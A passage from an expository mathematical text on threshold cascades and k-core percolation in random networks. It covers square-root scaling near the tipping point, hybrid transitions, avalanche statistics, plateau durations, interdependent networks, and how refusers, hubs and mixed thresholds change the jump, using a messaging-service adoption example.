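where a and b are positive constants. No linear term in Z appears, because the curve and the diagonal have the same slope at the point of contact. Setting the height to zero and taking the smaller solution gives

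$$Z = Z_c - \sqrt{\tfrac{a}{b}(f_c - f)}.$$

The final active share inherits the square root. For the messaging population, a is 27/32 and b is 4/3, and the result is

$$S \approx \frac{11}{32} - 1.19\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{9} - f}.$$

This approximation gives 30.4 percent for an 11 percent seed, the same as the exact solution, and 21.8 percent for a 10 percent seed, where the exact value is 21.9. Cutting the seed's distance from the tipping seed to a quarter halves the final share's distance from 34.4 percent, so the final share rises faster as the seed nears the tipping point. Raising the seed from 5 to 10 percent adds 15 points to the final share, while raising it by just 0.11 points, from 11 percent to the tipping seed of one ninth, adds four.

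Baxter and colleagues found the same square root in random graphs with unequal degrees, as long as the inequality is not extreme. The constants depend on the network, but the exponent is one half except at the point where damage to the network makes the jump disappear. The exponent there is one third.

### An Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree five

The equation is simpler for an Erdős–Rényi graph than for the messaging population, even though everybody in that population is alike, while some nodes in the graph have no neighbours and others have ten or more. The number of other neighbours of a node at the end of a link has the same Poisson distribution as the degree of a randomly chosen node. The formulas for Z and S are therefore the same, so S itself satisfies the self-consistency equation.

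Take again Baxter and colleagues' graph with mean degree five and a threshold of three. A node that is not a seed stays inactive if it has at most two active neighbours, so

$$1 - S = (1-f)\,e^{-5S}\left(1 + 5S + \tfrac{(5S)^2}{2}\right).$$

No simple formula gives S for a particular f, but the equation is easy to turn round:

$$f = 1 - \frac{(1-S)\,e^{5S}}{1 + 5S + (5S)^2/2}.$$

This is the seed fraction for which a given S is a solution. As S increases from zero, f first rises to a peak of 13.7 percent at S = 26.2 percent. It then falls to 5.2 percent at S = 63.4 percent, before rising again to 100 percent. (Setting the slope to zero gives a cubic equation, y³ − 4y² + 2y + 2 = 0 with y = 5S, whose two positive solutions are the peak and the trough.)

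The spreading process follows the rising part of this curve up to the peak. Once the seed fraction passes 13.7 percent, the only solution is on the far side of the trough, at S = 78.4 percent, so the active share jumps from about 26 to about 78 percent. For seed fractions between 5.2 and 13.7 percent, a solution with a high active share already exists, but activity that grows from random seeds stops before reaching it.

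The jump leaves more than a fifth of the network inactive, unlike in the messaging population. Half of the inactive nodes have fewer than three neighbours, so only seeding could activate them. Most of the others have enough neighbours, but too many of those neighbours stay inactive. Adding seeds above 13.7 percent raises the active total gradually, with no further jump.

### When a k-core appears

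The pruning version of the equation also applies to a problem without seeds. It can be used to find when a network that starts with no links, and gains them at random, acquires a k-core.

Let x now be the probability that a link leads to a node that survives pruning, given that the node at the near end survives. The near end already supplies one of the k neighbours required, so the far end needs at least k − 1 others. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree c, the number of other surviving neighbours is Poisson with mean cx. Therefore

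$$x = P(\text{Poisson}(cx) \ge k-1),$$

and the core contains a share P(Poisson(cx) ≥ k) of all nodes. Pruning starts from the full network, so the largest solution applies.

It helps to write y for the product cx and solve for the mean degree:

$$c = \frac{y}{P(\text{Poisson}(y) \ge k-1)}.$$

For k of three or more, the right-hand side is very large when y is close to zero, falls to a minimum, and rises again. If the mean degree is below that minimum, x = 0 is the only solution and a large core cannot exist. In 1996, Pittel, Spencer and Wormald proved in *Sudden emergence of a giant k-core in a random graph* that the core appears when the mean degree reaches this minimum.

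For k = 3 the denominator is 1 − e<sup>−y</sup>(1 + y). The minimum occurs where e<sup>y</sup> = 1 + y + y², which gives y = 1.793 and a mean degree of 3.35. The core's share at that moment is

$$1 - e^{-y}\left(1 + y + \tfrac{y^2}{2}\right) = 0.268.$$

Below a mean degree of 3.35, there is almost certainly no 3-core. Just above it, the 3-core contains about 27 percent of the nodes, each with an average of 3.6 neighbours inside the core. The core then grows very fast because of the square-root law, reaching 37 percent of the nodes at a mean degree of 3.40.

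Zhu and Chen (2017), in *Revealing the phase transition behaviors of k-core percolation in random networks*, tested the jump by simulation. They added links to random networks one at a time and recorded the largest increase in the k-core's size caused by a single link, with 512,000 runs for each network size. For k of three or more, this largest increase came when the core first appeared. The average size of this increase did not shrink as the networks grew, and it agreed with the theory.

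| k | Mean degree at which the k-core appears | Average largest jump, as a share of all nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.35 | 26.8% |
| 4 | 5.15 | 43.8% |
| 5 | 6.80 | 53.8% |

A single link can thus create a 3-core containing more than a quarter of the network, because many nodes are already close to supporting one another. Many other links would have had the same effect.

### Why a local equation predicts a global core

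Whether a node belongs to the core depends in principle on the entire network, but the equation describes only a tree growing outwards from one link. Mathematicians showed, with some effort, that this simplification is good enough.

*A simple solution to the k-core problem* (Janson and Luczak, 2005) analyzes the k-core by counting link-ends. A node is light if it has fewer than k links left, and heavy otherwise. The procedure repeatedly picks a random link-end on a light node, finds its partner, which is equally likely to be any other remaining link-end, and deletes both. It stops when no link-ends remain on light nodes, and the heavy nodes left form the core.

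They track this procedure with a number p that falls from one towards zero as it runs. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with n nodes, the number of remaining link-ends is close to ncp², and the number on heavy nodes is close to ncp times P(Poisson(cp) ≥ k − 1). The difference between them is the number on light nodes. Pruning stops the first time this difference reaches zero, which happens when

$$p = P(\text{Poisson}(cp) \ge k-1).$$

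This is the equation for x again. Since p decreases from one, it reaches the largest solution first. Near the tipping point the difference only just reaches zero, so small random fluctuations determine whether the pruning stops there or continues until nothing is left.

Riordan (2007), in *The k-core and branching processes*, instead worked directly with the tree. A node can belong to a large core only if it has at least k neighbours that each have at least k − 1 further neighbours, and so on outwards. This condition gives an upper limit on the size of the core fairly easily. It is harder to show that nodes that meet the condition out to some distance survive, since the support could still fail further away.

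Riordan found a stricter local property for which this does not happen. To check whether a node has it, one need only look out to a distance that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the network's size. Nodes with this property almost certainly support one another, so they all belong to the core, and they make up nearly all of the share that the equation predicts.

### Why the 2-core grows without a jump

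For k = 2, a node at the end of a link needs just one other surviving neighbour, so the equation is

$$x = 1 - e^{-cx}.$$

This is the equation for the size of the giant component, and its non-zero solution grows continuously from zero as the mean degree rises above one. The giant component and a large 2-core therefore appear at the same mean degree.

The 2-core and 3-core behave differently when x is very small. For k = 2, a node needs one other survivor, and its chance of having one is about cx. This exceeds x when c is greater than one, so a very thin core can sustain itself. For k = 3, a node needs two other survivors, and its chance of having them is only about (cx)²/2, which is far smaller than x. A thin 3-core would lose most of its support at every step of pruning and vanish, so any 3-core in a large Erdős–Rényi graph has to be big.

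The 2-core grows even more slowly at first than the giant component. A node belongs to it only if at least two links lead to survivors, so its share grows approximately as 2(c − 1)². At a mean degree of 1.1, the giant component contains 18 percent of the nodes and the 2-core only 1.7 percent. In Zhu and Chen's simulations, the largest increase in either one from a single link shrank towards zero as the networks grew, which is consistent with this gradual growth.

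A mean degree below one does not guarantee an empty 2-core. Any loop is a 2-core, and Janson and Luczak note that a sparse random graph may contain a few. The number of nodes in these loops does not grow with the network, so their share is negligible.

Spreading on a graph with three neighbours per node and a threshold of two is the mirror image of this case. A node at the end of a link needs both of its other neighbours, so Z = f + (1 − f)Z². The solutions are Z = 1 and

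$$Z = \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

The two solutions meet when f is one half, much as two solutions meet at one ninth in the messaging population. Here, however, they meet at Z = 1, where the network is already fully active, so activity cannot jump any higher.

Biskup and Schonmann show that when every node has d neighbours, the thresholds that produce a jump are those from two to d − 2. With a threshold of one, a single active neighbour is enough, so the curve has no flat start, and with a threshold of d − 1 it does not flatten at the top. A curve needs both features to cross the diagonal, touch it and then leave it. The smallest case is four neighbours and a threshold of two.

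### The transition that the total does not show

The active nodes link up into a giant active component at a continuous transition that comes before the jump. Fontes and Schonmann noticed both transitions on regular networks before Baxter and colleagues found them on more complex ones.

Calculating this earlier point also requires the probability that a link leads to an infinitely large cluster of active nodes. That probability is zero while all active clusters are small, and it grows continuously once each active node reached along a link leads on average to more than one other. The appearance of an infinite cluster changes how the active nodes are connected, but not how many there are.

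The corrected equations of Di Muro and colleagues place the earlier transition in the messaging population at a seed fraction of about 4.7 percent. Only 6.4 percent of the population uses the service at that stage, and nothing unusual happens to the number of users, but they already include a connected group that holds a fixed share of the population. The jump comes later, at a seed fraction of 11.1 percent.

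On the Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree five and a threshold of three, the giant active component appears at about 6.3 percent and the jump comes at 13.7 percent. Without the correction, the first figure would be about 9.7 percent.

A giant active component therefore does not mean that the rest of the network is about to activate. The component forms once there are enough active nodes to connect, but the jump requires enough inactive nodes to be close to their thresholds. On the graph with three neighbours per node and a threshold of two, a giant active component appears at 12.5 percent and no jump follows.

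### What "hybrid" means

The quantity of interest is singular at the critical point of a continuous (second-order) transition, whereas it varies smoothly on either side of the jump in an ordinary discontinuous (first-order) transition.

The k-core fits neither description. Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and Mendes, in *k-core (bootstrap) percolation on complex networks*, consider a network that loses nodes at random until a share p of them is left. As p falls to its critical value p<sub>c</sub>, the core shrinks towards a size well above zero, and then it disappears. This is a jump, but the way in which the core approaches its last size is singular:

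$$M(p) - M(p_c) \propto \sqrt{p - p_c},$$

where M is the core's share of the nodes. The transition is called hybrid, or mixed-order, because it combines the jump of one type with the singularity of the other.

The singularity exists on only one side of the critical point. A core that is losing nodes shrinks ever faster before it collapses, and below the critical point there is no core. In spreading, activity rises steeply just before it jumps to a high level. Immediately above the tipping seed, the messaging population is fully active, so extra seeds make no difference. On the Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree five, the active share is 78 percent just after the jump and rises at a moderate rate from there.

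The square root also has an infinite slope at zero distance, so the effect of one additional seed, averaged over a very large network, grows without limit as the seed fraction approaches the tipping seed. Goltsev and colleagues attribute this growth to the nodes with exactly k neighbours in the core, which drop out as soon as they lose one.

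## Nodes one step from flipping, avalanches and the course of a collapse

Near the tipping seed, one extra seed can activate many nodes, because a large share of the inactive nodes are only one active neighbour short of the threshold. These are called critical nodes, and under a threshold of r they have exactly r − 1 active neighbours. A connected group of them is a critical cluster. In the messaging population, the critical nodes are the non-users with exactly one contact on the service. If 10 percent of the population are seeds, 35 percent are critical nodes once the spreading stops.

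When any neighbour of a critical cluster activates, the whole cluster activates too. The member next to that neighbour now has r active neighbours, so it activates. This gives the next members the one active neighbour they lacked, and so on through the cluster. Goltsev and colleagues call this the domino principle. Inactive nodes just outside the cluster usually stay inactive, because they need at least two more active neighbours and gain only one.

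Short loops can break this last rule. In the eight-node network, E and F form a critical cluster after growth from A and B. Seeding F activates E and also G, a node outside the cluster with links to both. In a large random graph, an outside node rarely has two links to the same small cluster.

A critical node with d neighbours has d − r + 1 = k inactive ones, so it has exactly k neighbours in the matching core, the minimum it needs to stay. Goltsev and colleagues call the set of these nodes the corona of the core.

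### The branching number

Take a critical node that has just activated because a neighbour did. It had k inactive neighbours before, so k − 1 are left, and each of these activates in turn if it is critical. The branching number, B, is the average number of further activations that one activation directly causes:

$$B = (k-1)\,P(\text{an inactive neighbour is critical}).$$

In the messaging population, k − 1 is two. A node at the end of a link is critical if it is not a seed and exactly one of its three other neighbours is active, which has probability 3(1 − f)Z(1 − Z)². It is inactive with probability 1 − Z. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that an inactive neighbour is critical, so

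$$B = 6(1-f)Z(1-Z).$$

This is the slope of the right-hand side of the self-consistency equation, and the same calculation works for every d and r. The slope measures how much a node's chance of being active rises when its neighbours become slightly more likely to be active. It counts critical nodes because they are the only nodes that one more active neighbour would activate.

If B is below one, a triggered critical node causes B further activations on average, those cause B² more, and so on. Including the first node, the total is

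$$1 + B + B^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-B}.$$

The table shows how this amplification grows in the messaging population. The last column gives the average number of people who follow if one randomly chosen non-user joins after spreading has stopped. This number grows faster than 1/(1 − B) because the critical share also rises and this first person has three or four non-using contacts instead of two.

| Seed fraction | Critical nodes, share of population | Branching number | 1/(1 − B) | People who follow one extra user |
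| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 18.9% | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 34.7% | 0.75 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 11% | 37.3% | 0.93 | 13.7 | 22 |
| 11.1% | 37.5% | 0.98 | 44 | 74 |
| exactly 1/9 | 37.5% | 1 | no limit | no limit |

As the seed fraction rises from 10 to 11.1 percent, the share of critical nodes hardly changes, but one extra user leads fourteen times as many people to adopt. This happens because the critical nodes become better connected to one another. The chance that an inactive neighbour of a critical node is also critical rises from 0.375 to 0.49. At 0.5, chains of adoption no longer have a finite average length.

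### How large the avalanches are

At the tipping seed, a person in the messaging population who has just tipped has two non-using contacts left, each critical with probability one half. The chance that this person triggers neither contact is one quarter, exactly one contact one half, and both one quarter. Each person triggers one other on average, but a quarter of avalanches end with the first person. About 11 percent reach 100 people and about 1 percent reach 10,000.

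These figures follow a power law. Baxter and colleagues and Goltsev and colleagues both found that, at the transition, the probability of an avalanche of s nodes falls as

$$P(s) \propto s^{-3/2}.$$

An avalanche of exactly 1,000 nodes is thus about 32 times less likely than one of exactly 100. This decline is so slow that the average size is infinite in an infinite network. Away from the transition, the power law holds only up to a maximum size, which is inversely proportional to the distance from the transition. The mean size then grows as the inverse square root of the distance:

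$$\langle s\rangle \propto (f_c - f)^{-1/2}.$$

The same exponent follows from the square-root law for the final active share. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Unified framework for hybrid percolation transitions based on microscopic dynamics*, review the argument for pruning. When nodes are removed one by one, the total loss is the sum of all the avalanches, so the mean avalanche size is the slope of the core's size plotted against the number of nodes removed. Because the size follows a square root near the transition, this slope grows as the inverse square root of the distance to the transition. The variance in core size between random networks, multiplied by the number of nodes, grows faster, roughly as the inverse of that distance.

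The mean avalanche size diverges only as the seed fraction approaches the transition from below. On the Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree five and a threshold of three, the branching number rises to one as the seed fraction increases to 13.7 percent. Immediately after the jump it is 0.66, so triggering a critical node leads to about three activations on average, including its own.

Critical clusters are too small to account for the whole jump. Goltsev and colleagues estimate that the largest critical cluster at the transition has a size proportional to $N^{2/3}$, where N is the number of nodes in the network. In a population of one million, that is on the order of 10,000 people, or 1 percent, and the percentage shrinks as the population grows. An avalanche that activates two thirds of the population must therefore include many nodes that were not critical when it began.

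### Pruning step by step

Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2015), in *Critical dynamics of the k-core pruning process*, worked out how such an avalanche unfolds. They derived exact equations for how many nodes have each number of remaining neighbours at each round of pruning, solved them numerically for Erdős–Rényi graphs, and simulated networks of 100 million nodes. The pruning behaved in three different ways, depending on whether the initial mean degree was above, at or below the value at which the k-core appears, which is 3.35092 for k = 3.

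Above the threshold, pruning removes many nodes at first and then settles on the core. Eventually, the number of nodes removed at each step is a constant fraction of the number removed at the step before, and this fraction is the branching number. The decay is slower close to the threshold. By the fitted formula, the number of removals falls to 37 percent of its earlier value in about 15 steps at a mean degree of 3.36, but takes about 160 steps at 3.351.

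Exactly at the threshold, the number of removals per step falls as 1/t², where t is the number of steps so far. The branching number is approximately 1 − 2/t, so it approaches one without reaching it.

Below the threshold, the rapid early pruning gives way to a long plateau, during which the network loses very few nodes per step. Then the whole network collapses. For k = 3, the total duration is about

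$$T = \frac{9.13}{\sqrt{c_c - c}},$$

where c is the mean degree and c<sub>c</sub> its threshold value. That is 87 steps at a mean degree of 3.34 and about 2,100 steps at 3.3509.

The narrow gap between the curve and the diagonal explains this formula. In the spreading version, let δ be the distance beyond the tipping seed and z the distance of Z from the narrowest point of the gap. One round then raises Z by about aδ + bz², with the same constants a and b as in the square-root law. Adding up the time spent at each value of z gives

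$$T \approx \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dz}{a\delta + bz^2} = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{ab\,\delta}}.$$

On the other side of the transition, at the same distance δ, the process approaches its final state at a rate of 2√(abδ) per round. The corresponding time, 1/(2√(abδ)), is shorter than T by a factor of 2π, or about 6.28. Baxter and colleagues found factors of 6.29 for k = 3 and 6.28 for k = 5.

For the messaging population, the formula gives 31 rounds with 12 percent as seeds, about 100 with 11.2 percent and about 310 with 11.12 percent. Iterating the self-consistency equation with 12 percent as seeds shows the uneven pace. The share of the population using the service reaches 29 percent after five rounds, 41 percent after fifteen, 50 percent after twenty, 70 percent after twenty-five and 99.8 percent after thirty.

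### Why the plateau arises

Pruning removes critical nodes, but it also creates new ones. When a node drops out, any neighbour that had k + 1 remaining neighbours now has k and becomes critical, so losing one more will remove it.

At the start of the plateau, the branching number is slightly below one, so each step removes slightly fewer nodes than the last. As the damage accumulates, the branching number slowly rises. Above the threshold, removals stop before the branching number reaches one, and the core survives. Below the threshold, it reaches one while nodes are still being removed, and from then on each step removes more nodes than the last.

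Baxter and colleagues found that this turning point comes in the middle of the plateau. A giant critical cluster appears at the same moment, growing continuously from zero, and its presence guarantees the collapse. The number of removals per step is then at its lowest, and this minimum is proportional to the distance from the threshold. In their simulations, separate chains of removals rarely met during the plateau but often met at the beginning and during the final collapse, when many nodes lost several neighbours at once.

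The early part of the plateau looks much the same whether or not a collapse follows. On either side of the threshold, the rate of removal falls and the branching number is just below one. A difference of a few hundred-thousandths in mean degree can determine whether the network collapses.

### How long a plateau lasts in a finite network

The formula puts no upper limit on T, but in a finite network the plateau ends even at the transition itself. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal mechanism for hybrid percolation transitions*, followed individual avalanches on networks of about five million nodes. They simulated k-core pruning, Watts's fraction rule, a contagion model in which a first contact can weaken a node, and the failure of interdependent networks. In each case, the branching number of the avalanches that went on to sweep the network stayed near one for a long time, then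 rose sharply.

They argue that the length of this slow phase, in steps, is proportional to $N^{1/3}$, and they measured an exponent of 0.35 in the contagion model. An avalanche that starts from one node first grows as a thin tree and touches most nodes only once, leaving many of them weakened. After about $N^{1/3}$ steps, its branches start to loop back and reach weakened nodes a second time, which pushes the branching number above one.

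Interdependent networks are the best-studied example of this scaling. In the usual model, each node in one network depends on a partner in another, as a power station and its control computer might depend on each other. A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the giant component of its own network. Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, treated the failing nodes as a population in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring. At the critical point, the average number of offspring is

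$$B = 1 + \frac{CM}{N},$$

where M is the number of nodes that have failed so far and C is a constant.

The cube root follows from how such populations grow. When B is close to one, a line of descent that starts with a single failure survives for t generations with probability about 1/t. A surviving line then has about t members and has had about t² in all. B therefore exceeds one by about t²/N, which adds up to about t³/N over t generations. This becomes important when t³ is comparable to N. In a network of one million nodes, the plateau thus lasts on the order of 100 steps and involves about 10,000 failures, and only about one avalanche in a hundred gets that far.

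Starting with more failures makes collapse more likely. For n<sub>0</sub> initial failures at the critical point, Dilmoney and colleagues derived a collapse probability that can be written as

$$\Pi(n_0) = \frac{\int_0^{n_0} e^{-Cn^3/3N}\,dn}{\int_0^{\infty} e^{-Cn^3/3N}\,dn}.$$

The probability of collapse is proportional to the number of initial failures, n<sub>0</sub>, while n<sub>0</sub> is small, and reaches about 72 percent when Cn<sub>0</sub>³ equals N. A network with a thousand times as many nodes needs ten times as many initial failures for the same risk. Direct simulations of pairs of networks agreed with the formula. The average duration of a cascade and the average time to a collapse also depend on n<sub>0</sub> through n<sub>0</sub>³/N. A simple simulation of births and deaths without a network closely reproduced both averages.

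Dilmoney and colleagues point out that an ordinary epidemic at its critical point begins the same way. But each infection leaves fewer people to infect, so the branching number falls and the outbreak ends. In interdependent networks, each failure makes the survivors more fragile. Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024), in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, measured both plateau exponents, one half for distance and one third for size, in coupled superconducting films.

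The cube-root law assumes that the network is at its own critical point, which differs slightly from that of an infinite network. Baxter and colleagues' simulated network of 100 million nodes collapsed at a mean degree of 3.3511 and kept its core at 3.35111, while the theoretical threshold is 3.35092. Such differences are typically of order $N^{-1/2}$, so by the inverse-square-root law a network at the theoretical threshold should have a plateau of only about $N^{1/4}$ steps, or some 30 steps for a million nodes.

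Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, found the same $N^{-1/2}$ spread in a population where everyone observes everyone else. For one bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, the active share in their model obeys the same equation as Z in the messaging population. Their model also tips at one ninth, but the active share jumps from 25 percent instead of 34. Cascades that stall at the transition typically stop within about $N^{-1/4}$ of 25 percent, which is about three percentage points for a million people. The error in their limiting formula for the chance of full activation shrinks only as $N^{-1/6}$. This factor is still 0.1 for a million people, so formulas for infinite populations can be noticeably inaccurate even for large finite ones.

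### What carries over to cores

The argument for the cube root requires only that the branching number start at one and rise in proportion to the damage. K-core pruning meets both conditions, and the simulations by Lee and colleagues show the same slow phase and sudden acceleration. *Possible origin for the similar phase transitions in k-core and interdependent networks* (2023), by Gao and colleagues, also notes that the two kinds of network collapse have the same critical exponents for the size of the surviving part and for its fluctuations.

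However, k-cores and interdependent networks differ greatly in how many failures one failure can trigger. Losing a critical node in a k-core can directly remove at most k − 1 others, while losing one node in interdependent networks can cut a whole branch off the giant component. Dilmoney and colleagues found that the number of nodes lost in this way follows a broad power law up to a maximum. Their formula for the collapse probability may well have the same form for k-cores, but the constant C would have to be recalculated.

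When degrees are unequal, spreading with a uniform threshold can also branch more widely than ordinary core pruning. With r = 2, a critical node with 20 neighbours can trigger up to 18 others, whereas a critical node in a 3-core can trigger at most two, whatever its original degree. With a uniform threshold, the formula for B must therefore average over critical nodes with different numbers of inactive neighbours, and a few well-connected nodes can contribute much of the branching.

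### Jumps that start in one place

When most links are short, a sudden jump can also happen without a long plateau across the whole system. A cascade can take hold in one region and spread outwards, as a bubble grows in a boiling liquid. Physicists call this nucleation.

Xue, Gao and colleagues (*The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*, 2026) propose that the range of the dependencies determines which route a system takes. They simulated square lattices of up to 5,000 by 5,000 nodes in which each node depends on a partner within a set distance. When partners could be anywhere on the lattice, the results matched the theory for random networks: the surviving share approached the jump along a square-root curve, the branching number at the transition was one, and the plateau lasted about $N^{1/3}$ steps.

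When partners were at most 50 sites away, the jump came without the square-root approach. A slow phase still occurred, but only in a small area, and its duration grew as the two-thirds power of the dependency range, regardless of the lattice's size. A hole then opened and spread at a steady speed until the whole lattice had failed, which took time proportional to the lattice's width.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct routes to phase transitions in spatial activation systems*, found the same two routes in bootstrap percolation. They used a million nodes with a mean degree of ten and a threshold of six, and varied the typical link length. When links were as long as the system was wide, activity stayed on a plateau with a branching number near one and then jumped. When the typical length was 12 sites, an active region formed and its front advanced at a nearly constant speed.

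The two studies report different branching numbers during nucleation because they measured different things. Xue and colleagues removed randomly chosen nodes from a lattice near its transition and counted the immediate failures. This gave a branching number below one for typical locations. Zhang and colleagues followed the growing cascade itself and found a branching number above one after the active region had formed. A system can therefore look stable on average while a region that will destroy it is already growing.

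This also explains why the square-root behaviour is absent. *Hybrid spinodals for long-range cascades* (2024), by Bonamassa and colleagues, identifies that behaviour with the limit of metastability, the point at which the old state stops existing. Nucleation ends the old state before that point, while most of the system could still have remained in it.

### Time to intervene

Lee and colleagues call the plateau a "golden time" for preventing a large cascade, because the damage is still a vanishing share of the network. How useful this time is depends on what the person intervening knows.

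Suppose that 11.2 percent of the messaging population are seeds, just above the tipping seed, and that someone wants to stop the spread by persuading some non-users never to join. If they are chosen at random, the self-consistency equation becomes

$$Z = Z_0 + (1-v)\,[F(Z) - Z_0],$$

where F(Z) is the original right-hand side, Z<sub>0</sub> is the value of Z at the time of the intervention, and v is the share of the remaining non-users who will never join. The cascade stops early if this equation has a solution well below Z = 1.

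Before the first round, persuading about 0.5 percent of the non-users to refuse is enough, or some 5,000 people in a population of one million. Halfway through the plateau, after some 40 rounds, it takes about 6 percent of the remaining non-users, or some 38,000 people. The number rises because each refusal by then prevents fewer future activations, and many more of the remaining people are critical.

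The result is the opposite for someone who knows exactly who is about to join. Stopping everyone who would join in a single round ends the cascade, since nobody else gains an active neighbour. In the first round, that means stopping tens of thousands of people. Halfway through the plateau, only about 1,100 people in a million are about to join, so ending the cascade then requires stopping the fewest people.

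Baxter and colleagues found a similar peak in sensitivity in a simple model of a particle that slows as it passes through a bottleneck. A brief push in the middle changes the total travel time about three and a half times as much as the same push at the start.

A long plateau also requires the system to be very close to its transition. With 15 percent of the messaging population as seeds, everyone has joined after about 15 rounds, and with 20 percent, after about ten. The time available depends on how long a round takes. A hundred rounds would be ample time if people reconsidered once a month, but not if machines responded within milliseconds.

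## Networks and rules that remove, soften or move the jump

The messaging population jumps because everyone is willing to join, everyone needs the same two contacts, and the links are random. Relaxing any one of these conditions can shrink the jump, shift it or remove it.

### Refusers, damage and sparse networks

Suppose some people will never join, whatever their contacts do. Baxter and colleagues studied an equivalent problem, in which a random share of the nodes is missing from the network. If v is the share of refusers and f the share of seeds, both counted in the whole population, the equation for the messaging population becomes

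$$Z = f + (1-v-f)(3Z^2 - 2Z^3).$$

Solving it for different values of v shows the jump shrinking.

| Refusers | Tipping seed | Users just before the jump | Users just after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 11.1% | 34% | 100% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 43% | 89% |
| 15% | 15.6% | 52% | 79% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The jump vanishes when one person in six refuses. The right-hand side of the equation is steepest at Z = 1/2, where its slope is 1.5(1 − v − f). For a jump to occur, this curve must touch the diagonal and then rise above it. If more than one in six refuse, the curve is too flat to do so.

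Baxter and colleagues call the point where the jump vanishes the special critical point. There the curve meets the diagonal with the same slope and curvature, so the squared term behind the square-root law is zero. The next term is cubic, so the distance of Z from its critical value grows as the cube root of the distance of f from its critical value.

A cube root is still very steep. With one sixth of the population refusing, raising the seed from 16.6 to 16.8 percent lifts the share of users from 55 to 69 percent, which someone watching a real population could easily mistake for a jump. With a quarter refusing, the rise is gentle, and each extra percentage point of seeds adds about 2.5 points of users near the middle of the curve.

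In an Erdős–Rényi graph, deleting random nodes leaves a sparser Erdős–Rényi graph, so only the mean degree matters. Requiring the same three matches gives the mean degree that a jump needs: more than 3 for a threshold of two, 4.5 for three, 5.9 for four and 7.2 for five. The graph with mean degree five and a threshold of three therefore loses its jump once 10 percent of its nodes are gone. (Baxter and colleagues' numerical solution gives 10.7 percent.)

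The same figures determine the largest threshold that can produce a jump, which is three at a mean degree of five and seven at a mean degree of ten. Above that threshold, nodes need so many active neighbours that the seeds must directly cause most of the activation, and the active share rises smoothly as seeds are added.

### Networks with hubs

In many measured networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly as $d^{-\gamma}$. Baxter and colleagues found that if γ lies between two and three, any positive seed fraction activates a finite share of an infinite network, whatever the threshold, so the tipping seed is zero.

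The cause is the best-connected nodes. When a small share Z of links lead to active nodes, a node with 1/Z neighbours or more will usually have some active ones. The chance that a random link leads to such a hub is proportional to $Z^{\gamma-2}$, so for small Z the self-consistency equation is approximately

$$Z \approx f + (1-f)\,a\,Z^{\gamma-2},$$

where a is a constant. With γ = 2.5 the last term is proportional to √Z, which is far larger than Z when Z is small. A little activity therefore produces much more activity, and the process cannot stop at a low level.

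The jump returns in a finite network because the degrees have a maximum. Below a certain level of activity, even the largest hub is unlikely to have r active neighbours, so the last term is again proportional to $Z^r$. Baxter and colleagues confirmed numerically that a jump appears at a small seed fraction, which moves towards zero as the maximum degree increases.

In a network with γ = 2.5, a minimum degree of two and a threshold of two, a maximum degree of 100 gives a mean degree of 4.1, close to that of the messaging population, but a tipping seed of only 0.13 percent. At that seed, the active share jumps from 0.14 percent to about 60 percent. Raising the maximum degree to 1,000 lowers the tipping seed to 0.004 percent, or about 40 random nodes in a million. Hubs therefore make the jump easier to trigger in a real network and remove it only in the infinite limit.

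This argument depends on the count rule. It fails under Watts's fraction rule, because hubs are then the hardest nodes to activate. It also requires γ ≤ 3. For γ between 3 and 4, Baxter and colleagues found the usual two transitions, although the giant active component grows more slowly at first.

### Mixed thresholds

People differ in how much encouragement they need. Let Q(r) be the share of nodes with threshold r, independent of degree, and count seeds as nodes with a threshold of zero, so that Q(0) = f. Baxter and colleagues' general equation for an intact network is

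$$Z = \sum_{r} Q(r) \sum_{d} \frac{d\,P(d)}{c}\; P(\text{at least } r \text{ of } d-1 \text{ neighbours are active}),$$

where P(d) is the share of nodes with degree d, c is the mean degree, and each neighbour is active with probability Z. They left it unsolved for mixed thresholds, but an Erdős–Rényi graph makes it easy.

In one population with a mean degree of eight, every non-seed has a threshold of five. In another with the same mean degree and average threshold, the non-seeds are divided equally among the thresholds from two to eight.

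| Seed fraction | Active share, all thresholds five | Active share, thresholds two to eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 22% |
| 12% | 12% | 41% |
| 15% | 16% | 60% |
| 20% | 23% | 70% |
| 23% | 32% | 74% |
| 25% | 86% | 76% |

The uniform population jumps from 36 to 86 percent at a seed of 23.4 percent, while the mixed population has no jump. Each threshold group in the mixed population has an S-shaped response, but the steep parts fall at different levels of activity, so the average response is close to a straight line.

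Although the mixed population has no jump, at a seed of 15 percent it ends up with almost four times as many active nodes as the uniform one. Nodes with low thresholds activate early and help activate those with slightly higher ones.

Some ways of varying thresholds move the jump instead of removing it. In the messaging population, suppose a fifth of the non-seeds need one contact, a fifth need three, and the rest still need two. The average threshold is still two, and the active share still jumps from 34 to 100 percent, but at a seed of 4.8 percent instead of 11.1. Raising some thresholds without lowering others can remove the jump. If half the non-seeds need two contacts and half need three, the active share rises smoothly, reaching 100 percent at a seed of one third.

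That last population corresponds to pruning with k = 3 for half the nodes and k = 2 for the other half. Cellai and Lawlor (2011), in *Tricritical point in heterogeneous k-core percolation*, showed that a mixture of two values of k can have a tricritical point, where a line of continuous transitions turns into a line of jumps. *Critical phenomena in heterogeneous k-core percolation* (2012) reports such a point for the mixture of k = 2 and k = 3. On an Erdős–Rényi graph, it occurs when half the nodes have each value, and the core appears with a jump only if more than half have k = 3.

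Mixing two values of k that each produce a jump on their own may not remove the jump. The same paper finds that mixtures of 3 and 4 always jump, while in mixtures of 3 and 8 the line of jumps ends. The two values have to be far enough apart for the nodes with the higher k to drop out without causing the rest to drop out too.

### The same rule on a square grid

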